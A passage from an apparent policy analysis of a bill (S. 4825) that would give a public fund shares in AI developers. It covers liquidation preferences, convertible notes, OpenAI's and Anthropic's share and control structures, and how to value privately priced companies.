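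A law could instead give the fund only the newest preferred stock, with the same protections as the most recent investors. But a levy advertised as 5% would then take 11.6% of a $30 billion sale. If the newest round ranked ahead of the others, the levy would take 17.5%, because the fund would be paid first and recover its full $5.3 billion. Older investors, founders and staff would have good reason to complain. A company could also hold a tiny round just before the levy, sell a friendly investor preferred stock with no liquidation preference and no vetoes, and then give the fund the same stock. To prevent this, the law would need to ignore rounds below a minimum size.

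Lawmakers could also design a new class of shares for the fund. It might pay 5% of whatever shareholders receive in a sale, a dividend or a winding-up, and carry whatever voting rights lawmakers chose. Private companies already create share classes for particular holders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N common stock, held mainly by its strategic business partners. It has the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A stock but almost no votes, and it generally converts to Class A when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. A similar class would suit a government that wanted money without influence, because buyers of the fund's shares could still receive ordinary voting stock.

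A special class would protect the fund less well because the fund would be its only holder. Any payment that the drafters failed to define as a payout would bypass the fund, and no private investor would have the same reason to sue. Under a class-by-class levy, experienced investors hold the same stock as the fund and protect its interests while protecting their own. The class-by-class levy is therefore the better default unless the government particularly wants non-voting shares.

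### Whether free shares should carry a preference

A class-by-class levy still leaves the important choice of whether the fund's new preferred shares carry a preference. Investors have a preference because they put in cash and want it back before anyone else profits, but the fund will have put in none. If each of its new preferred shares carries a $100 preference, a 5% levy raises the example company's total preference from $40 billion to $42.1 billion. In many sales, the extra $2.1 billion would come out of what common stockholders receive.

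The law could instead keep the total preference at $40 billion and spread it over the larger number of preferred shares, which would cut each share's preference to $95. The fund would receive the same $3 billion from a $60 billion sale, but different people would pay for it.

| After a 5% levy and a $60bn sale | Public fund | Preferred investors | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | Nothing | $40bn | $20bn |
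| Fund has common only | $1.6bn | $40bn | $18.4bn |
| Every class, $100 preference on new shares | $3bn | $40bn | $17bn |
| Every class, total preference kept at $40bn | $3bn | $38bn | $19bn |
| Fund has preferred only | $5.3bn | $40bn | $14.7bn |

Every private owner loses the same 5% only if the total preference stays at $40 billion. If the new shares raise that total, founders and staff bear the whole $3 billion loss, or 15% of what they would have received.

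The effect is far larger under S. 4825. If each of the fund's 400 million preferred shares carried a $100 preference, the total preference would double to $80 billion. In a $60 billion sale, the fund and the private investors would take $30 billion each, and founders and staff would lose their entire $20 billion. They would receive money only if the company sold for more than $80 billion, up from $40 billion. If the total preference stayed at $40 billion, the fund would still get $30 billion, the investors would get $20 billion, and founders and staff would get $10 billion.

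The U.S. Senate text sets the number of shares in each class but does not mention preferences. Shares in the same class normally have the same terms, so the most likely reading is that the fund would receive the full $100 on each. This would hurt employees in particular. If a developer's stock awards lost most of their value, it would have to pay its researchers more in cash to keep them.

A lower preference on every preferred share treats all owners alike and keeps the fund's shares identical to the investors', which also makes them easier to resell. Investors would object because they paid $100 a share and their contract entitles them to that sum first. But if the levy is a charge on all owners, exempting the preference exempts the investors from it in the sales where the preference matters. Removing the preference from the fund's shares alone would satisfy the investors, but the fund would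 receive only $1.6 billion from the $60 billion sale, the same as with common stock.

### Claims that are not yet shares

Companies can promise unissued shares in several ways. A convertible note is a loan that can become stock, often at a discount to the price in the next funding round. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) works similarly but usually has no interest or repayment date. A warrant lets its holder buy new shares at a set price, and companies often give warrants to lenders and suppliers. Stock options give employees the same right, while restricted stock units give free shares to employees who stay long enough.

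Until a note converts, its holder is a lender and gets paid before any shareholder. Suppose the example company owes $10 billion in notes and a buyer pays $30 billion. The noteholders receive $10 billion and the preferred shareholders receive the other $20 billion. A fund with 5% of every class of stock receives $1 billion, or 3.3% of the price, instead of the $1.5 billion it would have received without the notes.

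Lenders' claims can also grow. Rijo describes an agreement under which Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying in cash. At that rate, a debt grows by 56% in five years.

Notes that convert after a one-time levy dilute the fund, often by an amount that can't be known in advance. A $10 billion note that converts at a 20% discount becomes 125 million shares if the next round is priced at $100 a share, and 250 million if at $50. With matching at 5%, the company would issue one share to the fund for every 19 it issued to noteholders, however many they received.

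Options need a different calculation because employees pay to use them. Suppose staff hold options on 100 million shares at $60 each, and the shares are worth $100. The staff would pay $6 billion, which would buy 60 million shares at $100, so only the other 40 million are in effect free. A 5% levy would take 57.9 million shares if all the options counted and 54.7 million if only the free part did. Listed companies make the same adjustment, called the treasury stock method, when they report earnings per share, as Amazon does in its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The method requires a current share price, which an unlisted company lacks. Restricted stock units are simpler, because the employee pays nothing and every share counts.

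### Anthropic's notes before its IPO

Anthropic relied heavily on claims of this kind before it listed in November. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026.

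Some of the convertible notes Amazon held became non-voting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025, and more converted in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon's accounts treated the notes as debt securities until they converted. A one-time levy on issued stock at the end of 2025 would therefore have counted the stock from the first conversion but missed the notes that converted in 2026, although Amazon held both.

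The $8 billion that Amazon lent would not have been a good guide to the notes' value either. Amazon recorded gains of $3.3 billion and $4.5 billion in the two quarters, mainly from the conversions. It recorded another $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because its Anthropic preferred stock had risen in value. By June, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's entire holding at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion.

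Anthropic's accounts show how large these claims had become. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Changes in the value of convertible notes, SAFEs and derivative liabilities (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price) accounted for about $72.4 billion of the net loss. When a company's share price rises, the shares it has promised to noteholders become more valuable, and its accounts can show the increase as a loss even though no cash has left the company. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing a Reuters report on the draft filing, gives a similar charge of about $34 billion for 2025.

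The charge for the first half of 2026 equals about 7.5% of Anthropic's $965 billion headline valuation, more than the 5% stake OpenAI has discussed giving the government. A levy on issued stock alone could therefore have left out a substantial part of the company. The charge is not an exact measure of what a levy on a single day would have missed, because it reflects a rise in value over six months, during which some of the notes converted.

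Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, describes the notes as "already de facto converted". On that view, a levy should have counted them from the start. A tax authority would have needed their conversion terms to do so, but Rijo found several conversion prices blacked out in the public documents. US rules let companies redact details that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors. A levy law should therefore require companies to give the tax authority the full contracts.

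### How S. 4825 would treat notes and conversions

On an ordinary reading, notes, SAFEs and warrants would fall outside the initial levy because S. 4825 counts only stock as a corporation's equity. The matching rule still applies when one of them later becomes stock, so most notes would only delay the levy. The bill expressly addresses later conversion only for staff awards, but its general rule covers "any case" in which a company issues equity.

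Some contracts could escape the levy altogether. An investor might accept one that pays the cash value of a set number of shares when the company is sold. The company would never issue the stock, so the fund would never receive a matching share. American tax authorities can sometimes treat a supposed loan as equity if it behaves like equity, and the bill lets the Treasury write regulations. But it would be safer for the statute to cover any contract whose payout depends mainly on the value of the company's shares. The bill already comes closer to this for partnerships, because it counts any interest in their capital or profits.

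A large levy might also persuade noteholders not to convert. Suppose a lender can turn a $10 billion note into 200 million shares of the example company, which is worth $120 billion before repaying the note. Without a levy, there would be 1.2 billion shares after conversion, each worth $100, and the lender's stake would be worth $20 billion. With a 50% levy and matching, there would be 2.4 billion shares worth $50 each. The lender's stake would then be worth $10 billion, the same amount it lent, so it might prefer repayment. Unless the contract adjusted the conversion price, a company that had expected to settle the debt in shares could need $10 billion in cash.

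The bill could also charge a company a second time when its preferred stock converts to common stock at an IPO. The fund already owns half of the preferred, so there is no good reason for another charge. But the conversion technically issues new common shares, and the bill does not exempt them. The exemption for levy shares does not explicitly cover shares that later replace them, and the rule on buybacks might stop the company from subtracting the converted preferred shares.

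After a 50% levy, the example company has 1.2 billion common and 800 million preferred shares, and the fund owns half of each. At the company's IPO, the preferred stock converts to common one for one. The table leaves out any new shares the company sells to the public in the IPO.

| How the law treats the conversion | Extra shares for the fund | Fund's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | None | 50% |
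| Tax on private investors' new common shares | 400 million | 58.3% |
| Tax on all the new common shares | 800 million | 64.3% |

A court would probably choose the first reading, because the bill aims for a 50% stake and the fund would already receive half of the shares issued in the conversion. Converting preferred stock into common stock is also generally untaxed under income tax law. Even so, a company could hardly sell shares to the public without knowing whether it owed the fund another 800 million shares.

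Anthropic's Class N stock shows that the problem could continue after an IPO. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google paid about $10 billion for Anthropic stock alongside the offering. The agreement provided for Class N shares at the IPO price, which Anthropic (2026) gives as $83, so Google would have received about 120 million shares. If S. 4825 had been in force, the fund would have received the same number. If Google later sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A. On the strictest reading of the bill, Anthropic would then owe the fund another 120 million shares, even though the sale brought Anthropic no money.

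New shares that a company sells for cash are a clearer case. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the listing, describes a planned offering of about 801 million new shares from the company and 24 million shares from existing holders. The bill would match only the new shares, because reselling an existing share does not issue a new one.

Congress could settle the doubt by exempting any share that replaces one already counted under the levy. The exemption should not cover all conversions, because a note that becomes stock is a new claim on the company's equity, and the fund has received nothing for it.

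## Nonprofit parents, profit caps and control shares

A levy law has to name the legal entity that must issue the shares. This is easy for the example company, because a single corporation employs the staff, owns the models and sells shares to investors. Other developers consist of several entities, some of which have no shares.

PitchBook (2026) contrasts Anthropic, a single corporation, with OpenAI, which has several entities. OpenAI has a nonprofit at the top and a for-profit corporation beneath it. A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot give the public fund an ownership stake. The corporation can, and its shares already give investors a claim on its subsidiaries' earnings.

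S. 4825 counts the receipts of a parent and its subsidiaries together but does not limit the levy to one of them. Suppose the example company moves its data centres into a wholly owned subsidiary. Read literally, the bill would make each company give the fund half of its equity. The fund would own half of the subsidiary directly and half of the parent, which would own the other half of the subsidiary. This would give the fund a claim to 75% of the data centres. A 5% levy collected twice in this way would take 9.75%. Congress could prevent this by levying only the company in which outside investors hold their shares.

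### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This let OpenAI raise private money while reserving most of the gains for its charitable mission if its AI became extraordinarily valuable.

Suppose the example company had a nonprofit parent and capped payouts at $300 a share, three times what its preferred investors paid. Its shareholders could then receive at most $300 billion in total. The table shows what the fund would get from a 5% levy if the law left that limit unchanged.

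| Company's total payout | All shareholders | Nonprofit | Fund with 5% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $100bn | Nothing | $5bn (5%) |
| $300bn | $300bn | Nothing | $15bn (5%) |
| $1 trillion | $300bn | $700bn | $15bn (1.5%) |
| $3 trillion | $300bn | $2.7 trillion | $15bn (0.5%) |

The fund would hold 5% of the shares but receive much less than 5% of the upside. Its percentage of the payout would be smallest if AI became as valuable as supporters of a levy expect.

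The fund might not get even $15 billion. OpenAI's caps were multiples of the money invested, and the fund would have invested nothing, so a cap of 100 times its investment would be zero. To avoid this, the law would have to treat the fund as having paid a price for its shares, such as the $100 that the preferred investors paid.

To receive 5% of everything, the fund would also need 5% of the nonprofit's claim to the excess, which would add $35 billion to its payout in the $1 trillion case. S. 4825 could have applied to that claim if it had been law in 2019, because OpenAI's for-profit arm began as a partnership and the bill counts any interest in a partnership's profits as equity. The fund would then have taken half of the excess from the nonprofit, which is a charity.

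### The 2025 recapitalisation

In an October 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI exchanged these capped claims for ordinary stock. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders' profits. Fortune (2025) described the ability to issue traditional equity as critical to raising the billions of dollars OpenAI would need.

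The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. All these owners have the same type of stock, with no cap on returns, so 5% of the stock now receives close to 5% of the gains.

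OpenAI's breakdown dates from the October 2025 closing, and shares sold in 2026 will have diluted any owner who did not buy more. Microsoft's stake had already fallen to 27% from the 32.5% it held before earlier rounds, according to CTech. If new investors took 15% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would have dropped to about 22% and Microsoft's to 23%. At the $852 billion headline valuation of March 2026, 22% would be worth about $188 billion, so the Foundation's stake would still have gained value.

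The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise from the October 2025 price would value the company at more than $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. The further the price exceeds the target, the more shares the Foundation receives.

Suppose the example company's nonprofit parent has a warrant to buy 100 million shares at $1,000 each, ten times the current price. If the share price reaches $2,000, the warrant is worth $100 billion, and the company can settle it by issuing 50 million shares. A public fund that held 5% would then hold about 4.8%. If the price stays below $1,000, the fund loses nothing to the warrant. The warrant resembles a much weaker version of the old cap, because other owners give up part of their gains only if the company becomes extremely valuable.

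### Whether the levy should dilute a charity

A 5% levy would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake to 24.7%, a loss of $6.5 billion at the October 2025 valuation. A 50% levy would cost it $65 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the Foundation will use its equity to pay for philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on reducing AI's risks.

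One option is to exempt the Foundation from the levy. It must already use its assets for charitable purposes, so a levy could take money from medical research to pay for a different public programme. American law also exempts most charities from income tax. The Foundation received its stake after nearly a year of talks between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a levy would partly undo the result of those talks.

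The opposing view is that a levy on a company should fall on all its owners. The corporate income tax already reduces the profits behind every share, and charities that own shares get no refund. The Foundation's board, which includes Altman, decides how to spend its money, and voters have no say. The Foundation's mission covers all of humanity, whereas the levy is meant to benefit one country's citizens. An exemption would also encourage founders to move their shares into friendly charities just before a levy.

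Exempting the Foundation would dilute the other owners more. If the fund received 5% of the company and the Foundation stayed at 26%, the other owners' combined stake would fall from 74% to 69%, a loss of 6.8% of their holdings instead of 5%. With a 50% levy, they would lose 68%. Alternatively, the fund could take 5% of only the shares the Foundation does not own, or 3.7% of the company.

S. 4825 contains no exemption for charitable owners. Under a 5% levy, such an exemption would protect too little money to justify the avoidance it would encourage. A 50% levy would seriously damage the charity, but exempting it would add to an already very heavy burden on staff and investors.

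Dilution need not weaken the Foundation's control, so the public fund could have very little power. The Foundation alone holds special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. The U.S. Senate text requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as their shares entitle them to, but half of OpenAI Group's ordinary stock might entitle them to none. If the Foundation's rights come with a separate class of stock, a class-by-class levy would give the fund half of that class, but the levy would not affect rights that come from charter terms naming the Foundation.

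### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's IPO came with a different arrangement, in which some shares give holders a financial stake and others give them control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and Anthropic itself both describe five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Claim to money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
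| A | Public investors and founders | Full | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
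| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders control most shareholder votes through the Class F share, however many new shares Anthropic sells. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days.

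The trust's job is to make sure Anthropic balances profit against its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They choose four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

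The two special shares therefore limit each other. The founders can win an ordinary shareholder vote, but the trust can choose most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### What a class-by-class levy would do to control shares

S. 4825 imposes a 50% levy on every class of shares, so applying it to Anthropic would create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the fund, neither of which would bring in any money.

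Class F has 50.1% of the general votes however many shares it contains, so the founders and the fund would presumably get 25.05% each. Half of Class A would give the fund another 24.95%, for a total of exactly 50%. The founders would lose their majority, and the fund could block any ordinary resolution.

The trust and the fund would also have to agree on most of the board. If they disagreed, neither could elect anyone, and the sitting directors would probably stay, because Delaware law generally keeps directors in office until someone elects their successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), explains that before the IPO, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. But the trust could not use a charter veto to stop the company from issuing a second Class T share to the fund, because the bill overrides such vetoes.

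The fund's directors would have different aims from the trust's. The bill would have them promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where these aims conflict with a public benefit corporation's duties. Anthropic has planned for someone outside its mission getting the Class T stock. The directors would then still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The bill would exempt the fund's directors from that requirement when they pursued the fund's goals.

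Some supporters of a levy would welcome this. They could argue that commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate have a better claim to oversee powerful AI than trustees who choose their own successors. A government would also be harder to push aside than trustees. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

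But Anthropic's checks depend on different people holding the special shares, and the same commission would hold half of each class. It could block the founders in a shareholder vote and the trust in a board election. With half of Class E, it could probably also stop employees from helping the founders overrule the trust. A president who gained influence over the commission would gain influence over all of these votes at once.

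A 5% levy would cause less trouble, although it would require issuing 5.26% of a Class F share. Anthropic could split the founders' share into 19 and issue one more to the fund. It made the opposite change to Class T in September, when it merged the trust's 1,000 shares into one. The fund would then have 5% of the votes in every class, too few to elect a director if the trust objected.

Even so, the founders' Class F votes would fall from 50.1% to 47.6%. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which would keep their combined vote above half for now. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would probably leave them with slightly less than half of the votes. A levy meant only to raise money could therefore end the founders' control.

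The law could avoid these effects by taking only shares that carry a claim to money. The fund would still receive the same percentage of Classes A and N, and its payouts would not change because the other classes pay nothing.

| What the fund receives | General votes, 50% levy | General votes, 5% levy | Who elects most of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class | 50% | 5% | Trust and fund jointly after a 50% levy; trust after a 5% levy |
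| Classes A and N | 24.95% | 2.5% | Trust |
| Class N only | None | None | Trust |

This is the better rule for a levy meant to raise money. The fund would rarely affect a vote, but the same is true of other Class A holders. Its votes would matter most if the founders could not agree. The Class F votes would then follow Class A, so a fund with half of Class A would direct half of all the votes. A legislature that wants more influence can write a board seat or a specific veto into the law.

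Lawmakers also need a rule for control shares that a company creates after the levy. Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared for its IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If a fund had already held 5% of the general votes, the new Class F share would have cut that to about 2.5% without costing the fund any money. Any unlisted developer could create a similar share before listing. Under S. 4825's matching rule, the fund would receive a founder share of its own. A law that leaves out control shares could instead guarantee the fund a minimum percentage of the votes.

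### Shares that a company sets aside for the public

Anthropic has also committed shares to its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes an initial commitment of 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Lichtenberg puts the initial commitment at 846.8 million Class N shares, which would be worth about $70 billion at the IPO price of $83.

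This is as large a percentage as OpenAI has discussed giving the government. A company that had made such a commitment might ask Congress to subtract it from a levy. But Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, so its shareholders still own those shares indirectly until the fund gives them away. Anthropic also decides who benefits. A levy law should give credit only for shares that have permanently left the company's control and gone to the state's fund.

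The law should also specify whether these shares count in calculating the levy. If S. 4825 treated them as outstanding, the state would receive another 846.8 million Class N shares to match them. If it ignored them and Anthropic later gave them to an outside charity, the state's stake would fall below 50% unless the law treated the gift as a new issue.

### Developers inside larger groups

A levy on SpaceX, which owns xAI, would also apply to its rocket and satellite businesses. Suppose a rocket company bought the example company, and the combined group was worth $500 billion, including $100 billion for the AI business. A 5% levy on the group would take shares worth $25 billion, equal to a quarter of the AI business's value. To take only 5% of that value, or $5 billion, the law would have to set the levy at 1% of the group.

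That 1% depends on an estimate of what the AI business is worth. If an appraiser valued it at $60 billion and the rest of the group at $400 billion, the right levy would be about 0.65%. A percentage levy normally needs no valuation, but it needs one when the developer is only part of a company.

The group could instead issue tracking stock, whose payouts depend on the results of one division. The fund would be paid as if it owned part of the AI business, and the group would not have to split up. But directors could charge too much of the group's rent, debt and staff costs to the AI division, and if the fund held all the tracking stock, no private investors would share its interest in challenging those charges.

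Under S. 4825, the parent of a listed group could not keep the AI company as a subsidiary, so it would probably have to distribute the AI company's shares to its own shareholders. The bill does not require the separated company to list, so a levy on a listed group could produce another unlisted developer with no market price or separate trading history.

Deciding what belongs in the new company would also be hard. The bill's definition of an AI data centre covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Some of these sites may mainly run search or video services, and Google might have to transfer them to its separated AI company and then rent back the capacity. The bill allows 90 days for this, whereas OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating its recapitalisation with two attorneys general.

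The bill is also unclear about what happens if a group misses the deadline. Under the bill, no tax applies until the separation is complete, but the separated company owes the tax from the deadline if the deadline comes first. A group that had not yet separated would have no such company to issue the shares. Congress could fill this gap by levying the parent's shares until the separation takes place.

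One separation rule would disrupt developers that have no other business. An AI company could not share any officer or director with an entity that is not an AI company. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the OpenAI Group board. Unless the Foundation counted as an AI company, those directors would have to leave one of the two boards. Anthropic would lose Vas Narasimhan as a director unless he stepped down as chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

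Separating the AI business from the rest of the group makes more sense for a 50% levy than for a small one. A government that takes half of an AI business has good reason to avoid taking a stake in the group's rocket business too. For a 5% levy, taking about 1% of the whole group's shares would be far less disruptive than separation, even if that figure came from a rough valuation.

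## Valuing a company priced only in funding rounds

A levy that takes a percentage of a company's shares does not require a valuation, but other parts of a levy law may, and each of those parts gives someone a reason to argue for a low one.

| Use of the valuation | What needs valuing | Who gains from a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Levy fixed in dollars but paid in shares | Whole company | Public fund, which receives more shares |
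| Exemption for companies below a certain size | Whole company | Owners |
| Choice to pay cash instead of shares | Shares the fund would have received | Owners |
| Compensation, if a court calls the levy a taking | Owners' loss | Government |
| Fund's accounts and yearly payouts | Fund's shares | Later recipients, because the fund pays out less now |

Owners could want the same appraiser to value their company low for one purpose and high for another. Suppose a law exempted companies worth less than $50 billion and charged the others a fixed dollar amount, payable in shares. The example company's owners would first argue that it was worth $49 billion. If they lost, they would argue that it was worth far more than $100 billion, so that the fund would get a smaller percentage of the company.

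### The latest funding round

The simplest method is to use the headline valuation, $100 billion for the example company, although this prices common stock as if it were the newest preferred stock.

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) measured the resulting error at 135 American companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. It identified 156 such companies founded after 1994 but excluded 21 whose share terms could not be established. Lawyers and law students read each company's charter and recorded what every class of shares would receive in a sale or an IPO. The average company had eight classes. The paper then calculated the total company value at which the newest investors' shares would be worth what those investors had paid, and used that total to value the other classes.

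Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations were on average 48% above the value their model gave. The newest share price overstated the value of common stock by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. A few extreme cases raised the average overvaluation. In their 2017 working paper, the average was 50%, the median was 37%, and the range was 5% to 250%.

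The worst cases came from unusually generous terms. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold preferred stock at $15.46 a share and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. Its headline valuation was $6 billion, but the model valued it at $2.2 billion. In 2008 SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, ahead of common stockholders. Its headline valuation rose by 36% from the previous round, while the model's estimate fell by 67%. A company could therefore raise its headline valuation by offering investors better protection.

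The study assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price, so if they overpaid in a boom, the corrected value is also too high. The professors also had to estimate the number of common shares, and assumed that 5% of all the shares in each headline valuation were staff options the company had not yet granted. In their standard example, removing those options cuts the overstatement from 30% to 23%.

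The averages may not apply to the largest AI developers either. The companies in the sample had an average headline valuation of $3.3 billion. Few buyers could afford a developer worth several hundred times that, so the right to be repaid first in a sale matters less. OpenAI's main owners already hold a single type of stock. If its later investors received the same stock, its headline valuation contains none of this error.

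Many investment funds ignore the difference between share classes in their accounts. Gornall and Strebulaev found that the fund manager John Hancock reported its common and newest preferred stock in the betting company DraftKings at the same price, although they estimated with their model that the preferred was worth 35% more. A public fund that received common stock and followed this practice would overstate its assets and pay out too much.

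Even when a company's share price is known, its valuation can depend on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after its IPO. Adding staff options and restricted stock units brings the total to 15.9 billion. At the final price of $83, the two counts give valuations of $1.09 trillion and $1.32 trillion, while SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* reports about $1.5 trillion. A levy fixed at $50 billion would take 4.6% of the company at the lowest valuation and 3.3% at the highest. A law that uses a dollar value should therefore specify which promised shares to include.

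### Dividing the value between classes

Appraisers can correct the headline valuation with an option pricing method. A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the thing's value rises above that price. Common stock in the example company is similar, because its holders receive money only if the company sells for more than the $40 billion that preferred investors take first.

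Common stockholders receive everything between $40 billion and $100 billion, the price above which preferred investors convert, and 60% of anything beyond that. Let V be the company's value today, and C(K) the value today of a right to whatever the company sells for above K. Then:

common stock = C($40 billion) − 0.4 × C($100 billion)

preferred stock = V − C($40 billion) + 0.4 × C($100 billion)

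The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives C(K):

C(K) = V × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(V/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T]/(σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

T is the number of years until the sale and r is the yearly interest rate. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the company's value is likely to swing in a year. N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d.

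Nobody knows the company's value, V, but investors have just paid $100 a share for preferred stock, which makes the whole class worth $40 billion. The appraiser tries different values of V until the formula gives that result. Suppose volatility is 60%, the sale is three years away and the interest rate is 4%. If V were $100 billion, the preferred stock would be worth $48 billion, or $120 a share. That is more than investors paid, so V must be lower.

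The company is worth about $77.7 billion. At that value, C($40 billion) is $48.8 billion and C($100 billion) is $27.7 billion. The common stock is worth $48.8 billion minus 40% of $27.7 billion, or $37.7 billion, which is about $63 a share. The preferred stock is worth the other $40 billion. The headline valuation therefore overstates the company's value by 29%, and the $100 price overstates the value of each common share by 59%.

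With the correction, a levy fixed at $5 billion would take 6.4% of the company instead of 5%. The correction would also change any compensation for a levy that took 5% of every holder's claims. At $100 a share, founders and staff would receive $3 billion for stock worth $1.9 billion.

A class-by-class levy simplifies the fund's accounts, because a 5% stake is worth 5% of V, or $3.9 billion, however the rest is divided. The appraiser still has to use the option method to find V, because the only known price is for preferred stock.

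The method requires the full contract terms and guesses about volatility and the date of the sale. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Assumptions | Whole company | Common stock, per share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% volatility, sale in 3 years | $78bn | $63 |
| 40% volatility, sale in 3 years | $77bn | $62 |
| 90% volatility, sale in 3 years | $82bn | $70 |
| 60% volatility, sale in 1 year | $72bn | $53 |
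| 60% volatility, sale in 5 years | $82bn | $70 |

The volatility makes little difference to the total. Gornall and Strebulaev, who used 90%, found the same in their standard example, where the overstatement stayed between 26% and 31% for volatilities from 50% to 130%. The sale date matters more, because if a sale is only a year away, the right to get $100 back explains most of the price investors paid. The price is then weaker evidence that they expect the company to become much more valuable.

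A mistake about the contract can distort the valuation more than either guess. In the professors' standard example, replacing a one-times liquidation preference with a two-times preference raises the overstatement from 30% to 94%. An appraiser who read only the press release for a funding round would miss this difference in terms.

### Why the gap closes before an IPO

The calculation above assumes that the company will be sold, but the liquidation preference normally disappears in an IPO. An investor who pays $100 for a preferred share a month before an IPO that is certain to happen is in effect buying a common share, so both should be worth about $100.

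If an IPO is likely but not certain, the value lies in between. The next table keeps the 60% volatility, three years and 4% interest, but varies the chance of an IPO that converts all the company's preferred stock.

| Chance of an IPO | Whole company | Common stock, per share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $78bn | $63 |
| 50% | $89bn | $82 |
| 90% | $98bn | $97 |
| Certain | $100bn | $100 |

These figures are based on the assumption that an IPO is equally likely however well the company does. In practice, a struggling company is more likely to be sold than listed, and that is when preferred investors need their protection. The real gap would therefore be somewhat wider than the table shows.

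Some investors also keep their protection in an IPO, through a right to extra shares if the IPO price is low, as Square's investors had, or a right to refuse conversion. According to Gornall and Strebulaev, 15% of the companies they studied had guaranteed their newest investors a return in an IPO, and 24% had let them veto an IPO at a low price. A tax authority should check for both rights before treating all the shares as equal.

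OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027, so differences between its share classes should matter less than whether investors paid a sensible price. The option method cannot show whether they did, because it takes the price of the newest shares as given.

### Forecasts and comparisons with listed companies

A discounted cash flow valuation does not rely on what investors paid. The appraiser forecasts the cash that the company will have left after its costs, taxes and investment, called free cash flow, and reduces later amounts because money in the future is worth less than money now. A simple version values the company from one future year onwards:

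value today = F × (1 + g)/(r − g) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

F is the free cash flow in year n, g is its yearly growth after that, and r is the return that investors require.

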